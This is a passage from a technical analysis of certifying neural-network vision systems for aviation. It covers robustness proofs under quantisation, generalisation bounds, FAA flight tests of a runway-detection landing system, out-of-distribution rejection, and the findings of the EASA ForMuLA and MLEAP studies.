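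A tracker then links detections across frames. It reports a new aircraft only after confirming it, and it can extrapolate a known track when the network misses a frame. Creating a false aircraft in one frame would therefore achieve little, but an attacker who suppresses a real aircraft from its first appearance could prevent the tracker from starting a track. Single-frame certificates do not account for this difference.

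Cima and colleagues describe two uses for the detector: advising a pilot and feeding a fully autonomous flight computer. A pilot would also see a small picture of each detected aircraft, which would make false detections easier to recognise but would not help with missed aircraft.

### From the trained network to the flight computer

Developers often shrink a network before installing it. Quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with, say, 8-bit integers. If the permitted range runs from α to β, the step between neighbouring values with $n$ bits is

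$$s = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^n-1}$$

When 8 bits cover a range of 0 to 6, the step is 0.024, so rounding shifts each value by up to 0.012. The software clips anything above 6. In static quantisation, developers choose the range by running a sample of representative images through the network, and Cima and colleagues warn that this range may suit other images less well. An attacked image could push values inside the network beyond it.

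They list three conditions, from strongest to weakest, under which the converted network $Tf$ keeps properties of the original $f$:

1. The two networks give identical outputs for every input.
2. Their outputs differ by less than a small amount η for every input.
3. They agree, or nearly agree, on average over the inputs expected in operation.

The second condition is enough to carry a certificate over. Suppose the original output moves by at most τ when the image changes from $x$ to $x'$. Then

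$$|Tf(x')-Tf(x)| \le \underbrace{|Tf(x')-f(x')|}_{\le\,\eta} + \underbrace{|f(x')-f(x)|}_{\le\,\tau} + \underbrace{|f(x)-Tf(x)|}_{\le\,\eta} \le \tau + 2\eta$$

If the certificate allows 0.5 m of drift and conversion changes no estimate by more than 0.1 m, the installed network can drift by at most 0.7 m. The third condition is too weak to give such a bound. Adversarial images almost never occur by chance, so the two networks could agree closely on average and still differ greatly on one of these images.

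Cima and colleagues expect the stronger conditions to be hard to prove, and the first may be impossible for quantisation. Where a property can't be carried over, they recommend testing the converted network directly on the flight hardware. This works for measuring accuracy, which needs only labelled images. It works less well for white-box attacks, because they need gradients and the flight computer only has to calculate outputs. Engineers could generate attacked images with the original network and replay them on the flight computer, but those images would not be the worst case for the converted network.

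Pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least, also changes the network and usually requires more training. But Cima and colleagues point out that smaller networks are easier to verify formally. A developer who wants a proof should therefore prune the network before verifying it.

### Guarantees about unseen images

The CoDANN studies give most of their attention to generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on images that it hasn't seen. In its presentation of the first study, EASA called a guarantee of this kind a crucial characteristic of learning assurance. CoDANN II illustrates it with a classical bound on the gap between the error on $N$ training images and the error on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

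$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $d$ measures how many different patterns the network design could fit. For a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, $d$ grows no faster than $WL\ln W$. Taking the unstated constant as 1, a network with a million weights and 20 layers has a $d$ of about 280 million. Getting the gap down to five percentage points would then take about a trillion images, while LARD 2.0 has 110,000.

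A bound based on testing is far more practical. If a network is chosen without using the test set, its measured error on 10,000 independent test images is within about 1.2 percentage points of its true error, at 95% confidence. Cima and colleagues accept either kind of bound, or a combination. The MLEAP consortium later tried several generalisation bounds and found that they could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones.

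These bounds describe average performance on images from the same source as the data, so they do not limit the damage from an attack. A network can have a low average error even when some small change to each image would cause a harmful error.

### The FAA flight tests and error analysis

The FAA's study of Daedalean's landing system is closer to the real task. One aim was to find out whether the camera could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails or is spoofed. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the system on two flights in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 approaches in their summary, but their appendix plots 20, with 11 from the first flight and nine from the second. They conclude that the system performed well and that they understood the failures.

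Daedalean reported in its announcement of the results (AVweb, 2022) that the system recognised runways both inside and outside its training data. This is useful evidence of generalisation, but the sample is small. Even 18 independent approaches without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

Part of the second flight took place in difficult light. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the scene looked to the crew. If a scene needs 20 milliseconds for a normal exposure, a 5-millisecond exposure records a quarter of the light, which multiplies every pixel by 0.25 on a linear scale. The largest contrast budget in the runway-detector proofs is 0.5. If that means factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the proofs do not cover this much darkening.

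Balduzzi and colleagues also altered runway crops with blurred squares and targeted patches to measure how sensitive the network was to each part of the image. They turned the results into heatmaps for approaches at Brno, Buochs and a Florida airfield. These heatmaps can reveal that a network relies on a road beside the runway, but they don't show the worst-case error. Blurring plain grass barely changes the image, so a heatmap may mark that region as unimportant even if a pattern painted there would cause a large error.

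Another analysis measures how errors in the runway's image geometry affect the computed distance, altitude, glide slope and sideways position. This could make a certificate for the second network more useful, because a proved limit on the geometry errors could be converted into a limit on position error in metres.

They also studied errors over time, since a Kalman filter helps less when successive errors are similar. Suppose six estimates in one second each have a typical error of 10 m. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 4 m if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 10 m if all six frames share the same error. Constant glare or a painted marking would produce this kind of shared error.

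### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The landing system also has an out-of-distribution detector, which checks whether an image resembles those for which the performance guarantees hold. Balduzzi and colleagues measured its precision and recall and showed examples of unsuitable images that it missed. The detector could catch a crop with no runway, but it might not flag an image altered by only one or two grey levels.

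This detector suggests a different property to prove. Among the failures in the safety assessment is erroneous guidance during landing that the system does not indicate. If $s(x')$ is the detector's score and the system rejects images that score above $t$, the matching requirement is

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le \tau \quad\text{or}\quad s(x') > t$$

for every permitted image $x'$. This is easier to satisfy than ordinary robustness, because the network may give a bad answer as long as the system rejects the image. The verifier would have to analyse both the network and the detector, however, and an attacker could still deny the aircraft its guidance by triggering rejections.

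### Formal methods in ForMuLA and MLEAP

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods for learned components. EASA's announcement links the study to the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. The study's use case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a component and does not use camera images.

The general method carries over to cameras, since a verifier can bound how far a position estimate moves when the inputs change, just as it can for a life estimate, but some useful properties don't carry over. For a worn bearing, an engineer could require that more vibration never lengthens the predicted life. No such rule exists for a single pixel, because brightening it might sharpen the runway's edge or hide it. EASA (2023) also lists scaling as an unresolved problem and leaves high-dimensional models,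 which include nearly all camera networks, to future research.

MLEAP took up that work with three use cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in inspection images, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Only the inspection task uses images, and it has no landing or taxiing aircraft. The consortium also tested methods on open-source examples from space, cars and healthcare. It assessed in advance which kinds of method suited each property:

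| Property | Expert judgement and trials | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, because the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained network | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical tests |
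| States the system can reach over time | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scalability | Needs human intervention | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

The first row suggests that formal methods would not cover both of the stability objectives that ForMuLA addressed. The fourth is consistent with the taxiing proofs that used generated images, in which only closed-loop analysis could show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

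According to EASA's MLEAP report, most verifiable properties are local, except in systems with few inputs. A system with five inputs, each divided into ten ranges, has 100,000 combinations, all of which a verifier could check. Dividing each value in a 128 × 128 colour image into ten ranges gives a number of combinations more than 49,000 digits long. The consortium also found that most of the tools were still academic, though a few industrial ones had begun to appear. It recommends combining statistical, formal and empirical methods.

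### What an applicant could submit

Neither study sets binding rules. The MLEAP report gives the consortium's opinions, and the FAA study is not FAA policy. EASA's guidance is in its Concept Paper. The second issue, published in March 2024, extends the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work in a team with them. *Artificial Intelligence*, the EASA notice that announced MLEAP's final report, links the findings to rulemaking task RMT.0742.

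The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE merged their committees on AI in aviation in 2019. In April 2021, according to Balduzzi and colleagues, the joint committee published a statement of concerns about existing standards. The committee's process standard is ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines exist on which tools and methods to use. MLEAP's comparison of methods does not set a norm, a perturbation budget or a share of images that must pass. An applicant would have to justify all three from the aircraft's requirements, such as the largest position error acceptable during landing.

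Published proofs could contribute to such a case if the applicant combined them with sampling, as the MLEAP consortium recommends. If a verifier proved a property for all 3,000 images in a random sample from the operational design domain, the applicant could conclude with 95% confidence that the property holds for at least 99.9% of images in that domain. At 191 seconds each, the proofs would take about a week on one machine, which is practical. But they are that fast because the detector takes images of 128 × 128 pixels and the proofs cover only one kind of brightness change. The classifiers that Airbus and Joby Aviation verified took images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

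Making those 3,000 images representative may be harder than proving anything about them. The consortium found that none of the tools it tried could separate the factors that determine whether a dataset is complete and representative, so experts still had to interpret the results. The traffic detector's domain covers pitch angles of ±30°, roll angles of ±60°, most of the daylight hours and altitudes from 300 feet above the ground to at least 15,000. Dividing pitch and roll into steps of 10°, and time and altitude into ten ranges each, gives 7,200 combinations, without counting differences in terrain, cloud or the other aircraft's appearance. A sample of 3,000 images would miss more than half of these combinations.
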